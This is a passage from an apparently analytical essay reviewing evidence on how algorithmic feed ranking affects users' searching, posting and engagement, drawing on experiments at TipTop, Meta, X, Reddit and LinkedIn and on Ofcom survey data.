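If good recommendations make people search less, people should search more when their recommendations get worse. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, reports an experiment that made recommendations much worse for a very large number of people on an Indian app with about 200 million monthly users. She calls the app TipTop to protect the company's identity. It resembles TikTok and grew quickly after India banned TikTok in 2020. Few users follow each other or post anything. Many come for greetings and devotional images to forward on WhatsApp, which is what "sharing" means on TipTop.

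In February 2023, TipTop stopped personalising the feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users. It replaced the numbers describing each person's tastes with random ones close to the average, so these users in effect got a random selection of posts. Another 6 million randomly chosen users kept the normal feed. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Kalra wanted to know what would happen to hateful posts, especially those attacking Muslims. She used Google's Perspective software to label posts as toxic and analysed the first month for 231,814 active users of the version in Hindi, which she could read herself. She set a low threshold to miss as few hateful posts as possible, so the software also flagged many harmless ones. The table gives averages per user.

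| First month | Normal feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the app | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Toxic shares per toxic view | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |
| Searches per post viewed | 0.104 | 0.120 | +15% |

Time spent fell by more than the number of posts seen, so people spent about a quarter less time on each post. They opened the app slightly less often, and the share who left it altogether rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

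Kalra concludes that users "seek out" posts the algorithm doesn't show them. Her main evidence, the 18% figure, is that people saw fewer toxic posts but became more likely to share the ones they saw. The pattern was strongest among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic before the experiment, who saw 49% fewer toxic posts but shared only 34% fewer.

But a higher rate of sharing doesn't require any seeking. Someone who forwards one toxic post a week shares 10% of those he sees if his feed shows him ten, and 20% if it shows him five. His rate doubles even though he only picks from what the feed shows him. The size of the rise also depends on how it is calculated. The 18% figure comes from averaging each user's own rate, so someone who saw two toxic posts counts as much as someone who saw fifty. Dividing all the toxic shares in each group by all the toxic views gives a rise of about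 10%.

The sharing figures better support another of Kalra's arguments, that a month of different posts hardly changed anyone's tastes. People became less willing to share the posts they saw overall, but no less willing to share toxic ones. The users with the least toxic feeds before the experiment saw about a third more toxic posts during it, but shared no more of them than before. Her survey of more than 8,000 users also found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups.

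TipTop recorded searches, a direct measure of seeking. With the random feed, searches per post viewed rose by 15%, but the number of posts viewed fell by 14%, so total searches probably hardly changed. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 26 searches a month with the normal feed and 25 with the random one. Both figures are probably too high, because people who viewed very few posts can push up the average number of searches per post. Posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of views and 0.004% of shares, far too few to explain the change in toxic sharing. The rise in searching was not clearly larger among the people who had lost the most toxic content, although it should have been if they were looking for it. Kalra accepts that the search data don't identify the mechanism.

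In the survey, people who used to see a lot of toxic content reported spending more time on other apps if they had been given the random feed. Switching apps means choosing a source, which is a kind of seeking, but they may well have switched to another feed and waited for content there.

When the feed got much worse, people mostly used it less, and they didn't search noticeably more in total. This counts against the idea that recommendations were keeping TipTop users from searching much more. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because an app for picking up good-morning messages attracts people who are happy to browse, and a month may be too short to form new habits.

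### Expecting the news to arrive

The studies so far measure what people do on one platform, but survey researchers have asked more broadly whether people who expect news to reach them stop looking for it. *Effects of the News-Finds-Me Perception in Communication* (Gil de Zúñiga, Weeks and Ardèvol-Abreu, 2017) reports repeated surveys of the same Americans. Those who believed that news would find them were less likely to use traditional news sources later on, and they knew less about politics. They came across more news on social media, but this didn't add to what they knew.

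This is the most direct evidence that waiting for content and seeking it can trade off, and it suggests that the tradeoff has a downside. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because the belief that important news will reach you is partly about friends passing things on, and the surveys predate TikTok's arrival in the United States. People who find politics boring may also be more likely to say they believe this, and would have read little political news anyway. Surveying the same people again helps establish which came first, but can't rule out a cause that was there all along. Someone who cancels her newspaper and starts looking up stories online also uses fewer traditional sources, but is still seeking news.

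### Searching inside the feed

Search may also have moved to places where researchers don't usually count it. In 2022 Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, said that in the company's studies almost 40% of young people looking for somewhere to have lunch went to TikTok or Instagram instead of Google's search or maps. Google had a reason to emphasise competition, because the American government was suing it over its dominance of search. But if the figure is roughly right, a study that counted only queries to search engines would show a decline in searching when people had just moved their searches to other apps.

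Feed apps make it easy to switch between searching and scrolling. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing posts about subjects such as fashion and travel, puts a search bar above the recommended posts on its main page. A person can open the app to look up a hotel and still be scrolling twenty minutes later, or see a jacket in the feed and search for where to buy it. Dividing such a session into seeking and waiting is partly guesswork. The app also often lists trending hashtags below the search bar, and tapping one is somewhere between searching and following a recommendation.

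People sometimes search to change their feed rather than to find something. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, the interview study of Chinese app users, describes people who search for new subjects because their feeds have become repetitive and they hope the system will respond with more variety. Our cook, for example, might search for "motorcycle repair" mainly to see fewer posts about lentil soup. A usage log would record this as an ordinary search. Interviews with 34 active users can't show how common such searches are, but if they are common, counts of in-app searches will overstate how much people look for particular things and miss some of their efforts to change their feeds.

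### Months of evidence, years of habit

The usual worry about feeds is that after years of getting videos without asking, people will lose the habit of looking for them. Most of the experiments are far too short to test this. Spotify's lasted two weeks, Netflix's 60 days and the one on MovieLens six months. TipTop kept its random feed running until the end of 2023, but Kalra's published results cover only the first month. The YouTube bots worked from 15 months of browsing records and replayed months of viewing in two or three days, so they tested how the recommender responds to a long history but couldn't show how a person changes over that time.

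Longer-term evidence is mostly observational. Anderson and colleagues tracked how Spotify users' listening changed over time but didn't control who got more recommendations. The company percentages for Netflix and YouTube come from different years and measure different things, so they can't show a trend.

There is reason to expect habits to matter, because when Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut down on social media, some of the reduction lasted afterwards. A habit of searching might fade in the same way when people don't need it. It might also survive, because people still search for addresses, recipes and symptoms even if their video apps choose what they watch.

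Cunningham and colleagues described platforms that kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods. Those platforms could check their logs to see whether these users typed more queries in their second year than in their first.

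## Are people posting less, and how is the decline explained?

Among British adults who use social media, 49% say they post, share or comment on it, down from 61% in 2024, according to *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a news release from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The share of people who explore new websites also fell, from 70% to 56%. Ofcom interprets the results as a sign that social media use is becoming more passive.

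### A twelve-point fall and a new survey

Ofcom questioned 7,533 people aged 16 and over between late September and late November 2025. Probably about 6,000 of them use social media, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of little more than one percentage point. Ofcom also changed its method that year, which is a bigger problem, and it warns that the trends are only "indicative".

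Before its 2026 report, Ofcom ran three separate surveys. According to Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), two of them, including the one on online behaviour, used only online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions on the internet. For the 2026 report, Ofcom returned to a single survey, which combines online panels with face-to-face interviews. If the question about posting was previously in a panel-only survey, as its subject suggests, the new sample probably includes more people who do little online. The share who post would then fall even if nobody had changed their habits.

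Several other answers moved sharply in the same year.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Post, share or comment on social media | 61% | 49% |
| Explore new websites | 70% | 56% |
| Think the benefits of being online outweigh the risks | 72% | 59% |
| Think social media is good for their mental health | 42% | 36% |
| Worry that their posts could cause problems later | 43% | 49% |
| Use AI tools | 31% | 54% |

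The first three questions have little in common, yet all three figures fell by 12 to 14 points. Earlier data gave no sign of a decline. Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2024* (2024) put the share who post, share or comment at 59% in 2023, in line with the year before. The share of internet users who upload their own videos rose from 28% in 2022 to 31% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. One would expect a different kind of sample to produce a sudden reversal on several questions at once, although people may also have become more negative about the internet in general. The jump in AI use is slight evidence against a change in the sample, because a less online sample should report less AI use, but AI use may have grown fast enough to hide that effect.

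The headline figure also counts people rather than posts. In 2023, it combined the 25% who said they posted, shared or commented often with the 33% who said they did so sometimes. Someone who went from posting every day to once a month could move from "often" to "sometimes" without changing the total.

Ofcom also interviews about 20 people at home every year, and some of them have stopped posting altogether. One interviewee, a 25-year-old whom Ofcom calls Brigit, said she now posts "very rarely" but would once have posted what she was having for dinner (quoted in McMahon, 2026, *Fewer UK adults posting on social media, Ofcom finds*). Interviews can suggest why people post less, but 20 people are too few to show how common it is. Some British adults have probably become more reluctant to post, but the survey can't establish how many.

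### What Meta's records show

Better evidence of a decline comes from the United States, where a lawsuit brought Meta's internal documents into court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta has no monopoly. His opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), reports that Americans spend 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. It also reports that original posts from friends make up less than 15% of the posts users see in Facebook's main feed and 5% in Instagram's. Another Meta document gives 25% for Facebook, possibly because it includes posts by others that friends have reshared.

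All these figures are shares, and a share can fall without anyone posting less. Suppose our cook spends 30 minutes a day on Instagram, three of them on her friends' posts. Instagram then adds Reels, and her daily total rises by 48%, to about 44 minutes. That is how much Reels raised viewing time in one of Meta's experiments. Her friends' share of her time falls from 10% to just under 7%, although she still spends three minutes a day on their posts.

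The evidence that friends post less comes from Meta's executives and staff. In one internal presentation, Instagram employees wrote that they were "running out of" posts by friends and family to show people. In another, Facebook employees thought that putting more friends' posts into the feed was "almost impossible" because public posting kept falling. In his history of the apps, Boasberg accepts that posting has fallen a great deal but gives no figure.

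He attributes the change to six developments. Smartphone ownership rose from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and group chats spread with it, which many people prefer to broadcasting to 1,000 acquaintances. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Algorithms became able to find an appealing video among billions. Friend lists became outdated as they filled up with people from old schools and summer camps. TikTok then built an app around strangers' videos, and Meta copied it. Posting to hundreds of people at once also became less socially accepted.

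Better data, better algorithms and TikTok mainly explain why people watch more videos by strangers. Group chats and changing norms are more direct reasons why people post less. A stale friend list could have both effects, since it makes the feed duller to read and gives people less reason to share things with the friends on it.

The dates of the documents help separate some of these causes. Boasberg's evidence for the change in norms includes an Instagram planning document for the second half of 2021 and a presentation to Snapchat's board from that December. Instagram had introduced Reels only in 2020, and the share of Instagram time that Americans spent on them more than tripled between early 2023 and early 2025. People were therefore already moving away from public posts before most of that growth, which may have sped up the decline but can't have started it. The dates don't rule out ranking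 as a cause, because both apps had been ranking their feeds for years by 2021.

### Did Meta neglect friends' posts?

The FTC offered a different explanation for the shortage of friends' posts. Users repeatedly told Meta in surveys that they wanted more of them. According to the FTC, Meta could ignore these requests because it faced too little competition, so it let the friend-sharing part of its apps deteriorate.

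Boasberg wrote that this theory "makes no sense" and gave three main reasons. Meta couldn't show posts that nobody had written, and Instagram's staff had concluded that their ranking algorithm was unlikely to be the cause of the shrinking share. People's behaviour didn't match what they said in surveys. And Meta had no financial reason to push Reels on unwilling viewers, since it shows fewer adverts among Reels and the shift was reducing its revenue in the short term.

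His evidence on behaviour comes from two experiments. In one, Facebook increased friends' content by 20% in some users' feeds and reduced it by 20% in others'. Time spent on Facebook hardly changed in either group. This suggests that people don't miss a few of their friends' posts enough to leave. But if friends supply 15 of every 100 posts, a 20% increase adds only three. The result also means that Meta could have shown people somewhat more of their friends' posts with almost no loss of viewing time. Facebook reported the test in the same presentation in which its staff called an increase "almost impossible". To run the test, Facebook must have had some friends' posts that it wasn't already showing, so a lack of supply wasn't the only limit on what it showed.

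The 48% figure comes from the other experiment, in which Instagram gave Reels to most users and withheld them from a control group. Users with Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that he had never seen anything else raise viewing time by nearly as much. Facebook got similar results.

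Time spent rose 48% and visits rose 10%, so the average visit became about a third longer. Most of the extra time therefore came from longer visits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and deliberate user, longer visits are the weakest evidence of what people want. The increase in visits and the drop in people leaving are better evidence that users valued Reels, but those effects were much smaller. Boasberg treats the whole 48% increase as a sign of what users "really seem to want".

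The argument about money is good evidence against the idea that Meta forced Reels on people for immediate profit. But Boasberg also found that Meta added Reels to defend itself against TikTok, and a company in that position may well give up some revenue to keep its audience. Meta could have been giving viewers what they wanted while doing little to keep their friends posting. Tuning a feed to hold each viewer's attention doesn't automatically account for whether the person who posted a photo gets any response.

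### What an antitrust ruling can establish

The court had to decide whether Meta has a monopoly now, not why people post less, so neither side needed to prove a complete explanation for the decline. The FTC carried the burden of proof, so when its evidence of underinvestment fell short, Judge Boasberg had to reject the claim. His rejection does not show that Meta's ranking had no effect on posting. He left open the possibility that the apps, though better than they were, are worse than they would be with more competition, and said that direct proof of this is "elusive".

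The ruling gives much stronger evidence about which apps compete for people's time. *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), a Congressional Research Service summary for members of Congress, lists five events and experiments that the court used. They include a study that paid people to use Facebook or Instagram less, India's ban on TikTok and a 2021 outage of Meta's apps. When TikTok went offline in the United States in January 2025, the largest share of the freed time went to Facebook, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in Lima-Strong's *Key Excerpts* (2025). All five show where people go when an app becomes unavailable or less attractive, but not what would make someone start posting again.

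Trial testimony has advantages over a company blog post, because witnesses are under oath and the other side can cross-examine them and produce documents that contradict them. But Meta's executives had an interest in playing down friends' posts, since that helped Meta's case. The internal presentations deserve more weight because staff wrote them to guide product decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that an appeals court would probably review the factual findings only for clear error, which makes them hard to overturn. An executive's account of what caused a trend is still an opinion rather than a measurement, even if the findings stand.

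### Old posts, private chats and Stories

Our cook has taken a photo of her lentil soup. In 2012 she would have posted it on Facebook. Now she sends it to a group chat with five friends, so a researcher who counts public posts records one fewer. She might have several reasons for this, and the researcher can't tell from the count which ones apply.

People may be posting less because they worry about how their posts will look in ten years. In Ofcom's survey, the share of adults who fear that their online posts could cause them problems later rose from 43% to 49%, though a change in the survey's method affects this comparison. Some of Ofcom's interviewees say they have become more careful and now prefer posts that disappear, such as Instagram Stories, to permanent ones. Ofcom's *Teens on screens* (2023) had already described children and young adults as more self-conscious and less likely to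 post videos. But worry may also be a consequence of posting, since someone who has never written anything online has little to worry about. To show that fear causes the decline, Ofcom would need to follow the same people and see whether those who became more worried then posted less.

The popularity of Stories seems to support this explanation, because a Story disappears after 24 hours. But it also fits an explanation based on ranking. On Facebook, Stories come from friends and followed accounts and appear apart from the main feed, so a friend's photo doesn't have to compete there with strangers' videos. Someone who has given up on reaching friends through the main feed would therefore also have a reason to use Stories. Either way, a switch to Stories can't by itself explain Ofcom's 12-point fall, since people who share Stories are still posting.

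Private messages, now the main way people share, could explain the decline in posting. If people have moved their conversations rather than ended them, it is wrong to call them passive. Matt Navarra, a social media consultant, told McMahon that social media is becoming "less public" rather than less social. A group chat also offers a dependable audience, because its few members will probably see a message and someone will reply.

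However, people often use messages to pass on things other people made. Sending a friend a stranger's dal video counts as sharing, but it doesn't give the friend any news of the sender's life. People could therefore be sharing as much as before, or more, while making less themselves. Boasberg's account supports both trends in general terms, but it contains no totals to compare.

The novelty may also have worn off. Ysabel Gerrard, a lecturer in digital media at the University of Sheffield, told McMahon that posting updates and photos was exciting in the mid-to-late 2000s and no longer is. This explanation is hard to test because almost any decline in an old habit fits it. But it would predict a gradual fall, and Ofcom's figures held steady for several years, then dropped in a single year.

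The move to video also makes posting harder, because a short film that looks respectable beside professional ones takes more effort than a sentence or a photograph. Navarra thinks people begin to behave like viewers when a platform feels like television. Yet more British adults uploaded their own videos each year up to 2024, including 60% of internet users aged 25 to 34. Video may discourage some people who used to post pictures while attracting others who like making films.

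The evidence suggests that private messaging is the largest cause. Testimony and Meta's documents support this explanation, the timing fits, and it accounts for where the sharing went. Fear of old posts probably contributes, particularly to the preference for Stories. The role of ranking is less certain. Instagram's staff doubted that the algorithm caused the drop in friends' share of the feed, but they were explaining what viewers saw. An algorithm could also discourage people from posting, and the resulting shortage would look like a supply problem even though ranking had caused it.

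### Could less posting lead to still less posting?

Suppose our cook's friends post less, so Facebook fills the gaps in her feed with strangers' videos. Facebook does the same in her friends' feeds, so fewer of them see the next photo she posts. She gets two comments instead of six and doesn't post the following week, which leaves another gap in her friends' feeds for Facebook to fill.

Boasberg describes the first part of this loop when he writes that Meta has to turn to content from strangers because there are fewer posts from friends. He also says that the change in norms both resulted from the other five developments and reinforced them. He doesn't show that the strangers' videos shrank anyone's audience, or that people with smaller audiences then stopped posting.

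The loop isn't inevitable, because people who post less also leave more room for one another. If friends publish $N$ posts in a week and see one another's posts $V$ times in total, the average audience for a post is

$$A=\frac{V}{N}$$

The average audience for a post shrinks only if views fall faster than the number of posts. Suppose a circle of friends publishes 100 posts and sees them 3,000 times in total, an average of 30 views each. If they cut back to 80 posts and the views fall to 2,400, the average is still 30, and nobody has a new reason to stop posting. If strangers' videos take up so much of the feed that views of those 80 posts fall to 1,600, the average drops to 20.

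Friends' share of viewing time has fallen on both Facebook and Instagram. Working out how the average post's audience changed would also require the change in total viewing time and the number of posts people published, and not all of these figures are public. If posting fell by half, for example, the remaining posts may have gained viewers.

A shrinking audience reduces posting only if people respond to it. Some people post for the comments, but others keep a profile as a kind of diary and may hardly notice the change. The first people to stop may also be those whose posts already got the least attention, in which case their friends' feeds would lose very little.

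Neither of the experiments that Boasberg relies on tests this. He reports their effects on viewing time and, for Reels, on visits and departures, but not on how much people posted. The test of friends' content would have been a poor way to find out, because it changed what some users saw, not who saw their posts. If Facebook had given 20% more friends' content to 1% of its users, someone with 200 friends would have had about two of them in the test, and her audience would have grown by around 0.2%. She could not have noticed so small a change, so the researchers would have learned nothing about the loop from her posting.

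In a suitable experiment, the platform would choose people at random and show their posts to more of their friends, or change the feeds of whole groups of friends together. It could then count what they posted over the following months. It would also need to check whether extra posts by one person led her friends to post more, since that would make the process a loop. Experiments that change the ranking for individuals can still show whether a different feed makes those people comment or share more.

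### Feeds of AI-generated video

A feed of friends' posts depends on nearly everyone posting. If our cook has 200 friends and 150 of them stop, only the other 50 can fill her feed. A feed of strangers' videos needs far fewer contributors, because one popular video can appear in millions of feeds.

AI-generated video could further reduce the number of people needed to supply a feed. In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, in its Meta AI app. Users could describe a video in words and publish the result, or change someone else's. They didn't need a camera, but they still had to think of an idea and type it. These users would count as posting under the usual definitions. A feed like Vibes could therefore raise the share of people who post, because typing a sentence is much easier than filming and editing a clip.

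Mark Zuckerberg described a supply of personalised content to investors in 2026. It would go further if nobody had to prompt it. A system that knew our cook was interested in lentils could generate a soup video for her alone. It would then depend less on the creators who now make Reels. They have more to lose from this than her friends do, because ordinary users had already become much less important to the feed when Meta filled it with strangers' videos.

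Friends are still useful to Meta in a way that generated videos can't easily replace. Boasberg found that connecting with friends remains an important part of both Facebook and Instagram, even though it is no longer the main feature, and people often send videos they like to someone. For that, Meta needs users' friends to be on the app and willing to answer messages, but it doesn't need them to post.

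## What happens to participation when a platform changes the ranking?

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking partly to make people participate more. Mark Zuckerberg changed his product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with one another, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

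The company was also worried about falling participation, a motive it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, such as a paragraph and photo shared when a dog dies, had been falling for years despite every attempt to stop the decline. Staff feared that people would eventually leave. They never found out why participation was falling, though they thought the amount of video and other professional content was probably part of the problem. According to Metz, who saw internal documents for CNN Business, Facebook came up with its plan in December 2017, weeks before launching it.

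### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook's new target was "meaningful social interactions", a score adjusted for how close the people interacting were. A post earned one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment, message or reshare. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, lists comments at 15 to 30 points and emoji reactions at zero to two by September 2020.

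As with Twitter's large weight on replies, such a formula favours posts that start quarrels as well as posts that start friendly conversations.

In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The change mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. It also slowed what Hagey and Horwitz call the "free fall" in comments, though comments were still falling. So people seem to have commented more than they would have under the old ranking, but it isn't clear by how much. Hagey and Horwitz report no recovery in original posts, which Facebook had also hoped to encourage.

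Many of the comments can't have been the kind Zuckerberg wanted. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that a post on things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining because it relied on Facebook for readers, but Facebook's own data scientists also wrote of "unhealthy side effects". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. The formula gave publishers and parties as much reason to seek comments as it gave friends, and publishers and parties had staff to work on it.

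### Newest first on Facebook and Instagram

Meta and a team of outside academics later tested the effect of removing algorithmic ranking in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). They recruited adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. For three months around the 2020 American election, they randomly assigned those who consented to either the normal feed or a chronological one. The academics had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda.

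People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American monthly user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the research team's announcement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). These figures imply that the chronological feed cut time by about 21% (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) misreads the comparison and gives the cut as 73%.

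Iyer also quotes figures on where some of the time went. Over the whole study, Instagram users with the chronological feed spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok (up 36%) and 5.63 more hours on YouTube (up 20%), or about a minute and a half and just under four minutes more a day. They had partly replaced Instagram's ranked feed with other ranked feeds, and Instagram's figures would not include any comments they left on TikTok.

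Likes, comments and reshares all fell on both platforms, and Guess and colleagues call the overall drop in activity substantial. But ranking may increase participation largely by keeping people in the app for longer, so people with the chronological feed weren't necessarily less inclined to respond to what they saw. Someone who leaves one comment an hour will leave 21% fewer comments if she spends 21% less time in the app. Kalra's random feed in India cut both time and sharing by 35%, which fits this explanation.

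A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Clicks and reactions fell, and time spent on Facebook dropped by about 5%, from 73% to 64% above the average user's. Friends' share of the feed also fell by ten percentage points, evidently because much of what they had been supplying was other people's material. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and those who did were unusually heavy users.

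### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching people from a ranked feed to a chronological one and the reverse, without X's cooperation. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic tab and a chronological one. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the experiment. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

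The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some people switched feeds and others kept the one they had. About 85% said they used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
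| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Followed a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.8% |

Switching on X's algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. Switching it off lowered the index by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Gauthier and colleagues built the index from survey answers about using X, so it doesn't count the posts or comments people wrote.

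The researchers could also see which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, whose posts the algorithm favoured. As a result, their chronological tabs contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The 60% figure comes from the small group who installed a browser extension to record their feeds.

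People who switched the algorithm off followed much the same accounts as those who kept it on. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that an algorithm leads people to follow accounts that they keep following once it is gone. The inference is reasonable, but it combines results from two groups, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand were older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results, but these people may also have cared more about controlling what they saw, which the surveys didn't measure.

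If the conclusion is right, the "chronological" feeds in the Facebook and Instagram experiment would still have been partly shaped by the ranking algorithm that the researchers had removed. Participants had used ranked feeds for years and had presumably followed some accounts because of them.

### Bigger audiences for posts that already have one

Gauthier and colleagues also found that the median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes and 56 comments, compared with 40 likes and three comments in the chronological feed. Part of the gap must exist because chronological feeds show newer posts, which have had less time to collect reactions. Still, a fourth comment is much more likely to encourage the person who wrote the post than a fifty-seventh, even though both readers have participated equally.

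Twitter's introduction of a ranked timeline in March 2016 increased likes on German newspapers' tweets by 20% and retweets by 15% within 30 days. Jönköping University's *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (2024) summarises the research, in which Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz compared reactions to the tweets with reactions to the same newspapers' Facebook posts. Outlets and topics that were already popular gained most, and sensational stories gained more than serious ones. The study didn't measure whether readers wrote more tweets of their own.

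*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) measured how much a post's position on Reddit affects commenting. Moehring used published code to reconstruct the ranking scores in the site's largest politics community, then looked at what happened when one post's score just overtook another's. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments a post received by 43.6%.

Comments on the top post may partly replace comments that people would have left on lower posts. Moehring therefore used a model of users' choices to estimate total commenting under rankings that Reddit wasn't using. A personalised feed designed to maximise comments would get only about 2% more of them than a feed with the same goal that showed everyone the same order. Ranking can thus greatly affect where people comment without much changing how much they comment. The model assumes that position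 matters only because people are more likely to see posts near the top, and it covers people discussing politics, who may need little encouragement to comment.

### How people can do more and still post less

Individual users mostly respond more when a feed ranks posts for engagement. Yet Meta's executives testified that public posting has fallen sharply, and Ofcom found that fewer British adults say they post, share or comment. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things.

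Most of the gains above are in likes, retweets, comments or time, all of which can rise while people write fewer posts. Facebook's 2018 change suggests that engagement and posting don't always move together, since the new ranking affected comments but apparently not original posts.

Chronological feeds may also do worse in these comparisons because they run out. If our cook's friends and the pages she follows publish 60 posts a day, she can read them all in twenty minutes and close the app. A feed that adds strangers' posts doesn't run out. She would leave fewer comments with the chronological feed even if she liked it better and were just as willing to reply. The less her friends post, the sooner her feed ends, so a general decline in posting would itself make ranking look better in this kind of test.

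These experiments may also have been too short to capture some changes in participation, as they lasted from seven weeks to three months. Someone who has shared photos with the same friends for ten years may take longer than that to notice that fewer of them reply, and even longer to stop sharing photos.

Like Facebook's test of friends' content, these experiments did not change friends' feeds, so the audiences for participants' posts hardly changed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter's timeline, notes that the work of Guess and colleagues therefore couldn't capture "general equilibrium" effects, such as changes in what people produce in response to ranking.

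Such effects could even reverse the result. Suppose that ranking our cook's own feed shows her more posts she wants to answer, and she writes half a post more each month. Ranking her friends' feeds pushes her posts below strangers' videos, so she gets fewer comments and writes two fewer posts a month. An experiment that ranked only her feed would find an increase of half a post a month, but ranking everyone's feed would reduce her posting by one and a half posts. These numbers are invented, but the Facebook, Instagram and X results don't rule them out.

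Cunningham (2023) made a similar argument about political polarisation after Meta's election experiments found no clear effect on it. The experiments changed individuals' feeds but not those of their friends and family, and measured attitudes after about six weeks. Cunningham guessed that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times as large as such experiments would detect, but doubted on other grounds that social media was the main cause of polarisation. There is no reason to expect the same multiple for posting. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to chronological feeds on X and found that political camps became less separate across the network, although the real experiment had found no significant change in individuals' polarisation.

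### Changing the friends' feeds

LinkedIn has run experiments that measure how changes to other people's feeds affect a person. In *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*, Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019) select a member and give either the new ranking or the old one to as many of her connections as possible. Her own ranking can stay the same. Comparing thousands of such members shows how much the new ranking affects people through their connections.

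Researchers tested a ranking that reduced engagement by 5% among the people who received it but raised their comments, likes and reshares by 16%. Among about 80,000 members who kept the old ranking, those whose connections had the new one engaged 3.1% more than those whose connections didn't, presumably because their connections were sharing more that was worth reading. An ordinary test, which measures engagement only among the people who receive the new ranking, would have made the change look like a failure.

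Another of their experiments comes closest to testing whether a smaller audience makes people post less. LinkedIn shifted attention from members who already got many likes and comments to members who got few. Members became 0.3% more likely to contribute new content and 1% more likely to like something. These figures combine people who gained attention with people who lost it, so the response among those who gained may have been larger. The evidence is weak because differences of this size would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the change had no effect.

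Later tests at LinkedIn point the same way. *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (2023) describes a test of a ranking that favoured creators' posts when viewers were likely to respond to them. After three weeks, the number of members in one category of creator was 0.7% higher. LinkedIn then had to end the test because other experiments needed the users. In a 14-day test of a similar change, *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) found that creators were more active and more likely to keep posting. People post on LinkedIn partly to advance their careers, so they may respond to an audience differently from people posting for friends. But ranking can evidently affect posting, at least slightly and within weeks, through the responses people get.

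Meta has shown how an ordinary test can miss this. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a two-week trial of a new way to reply to Facebook Stories, in which Meta assigned some users individually and others in clusters of connected users. With individual assignment, the measured effects on people who create Stories were smaller and not statistically significant. Creators in both the test and control groups could receive replies from viewers with either design, so the two groups had similar experiences.

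### How much a test of individuals misses

Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, calculated the size of this error in simulated social networks. In the main model, people write more when they see their friends write more. Suppose a new feature directly leads each person to write one extra post a month, and that one extra post from each of her friends would lead our cook to write half a post more. If everyone gets the feature, her friends' extra posts prompt her to add half a post, the next round adds a quarter, and so on:

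$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=2$$

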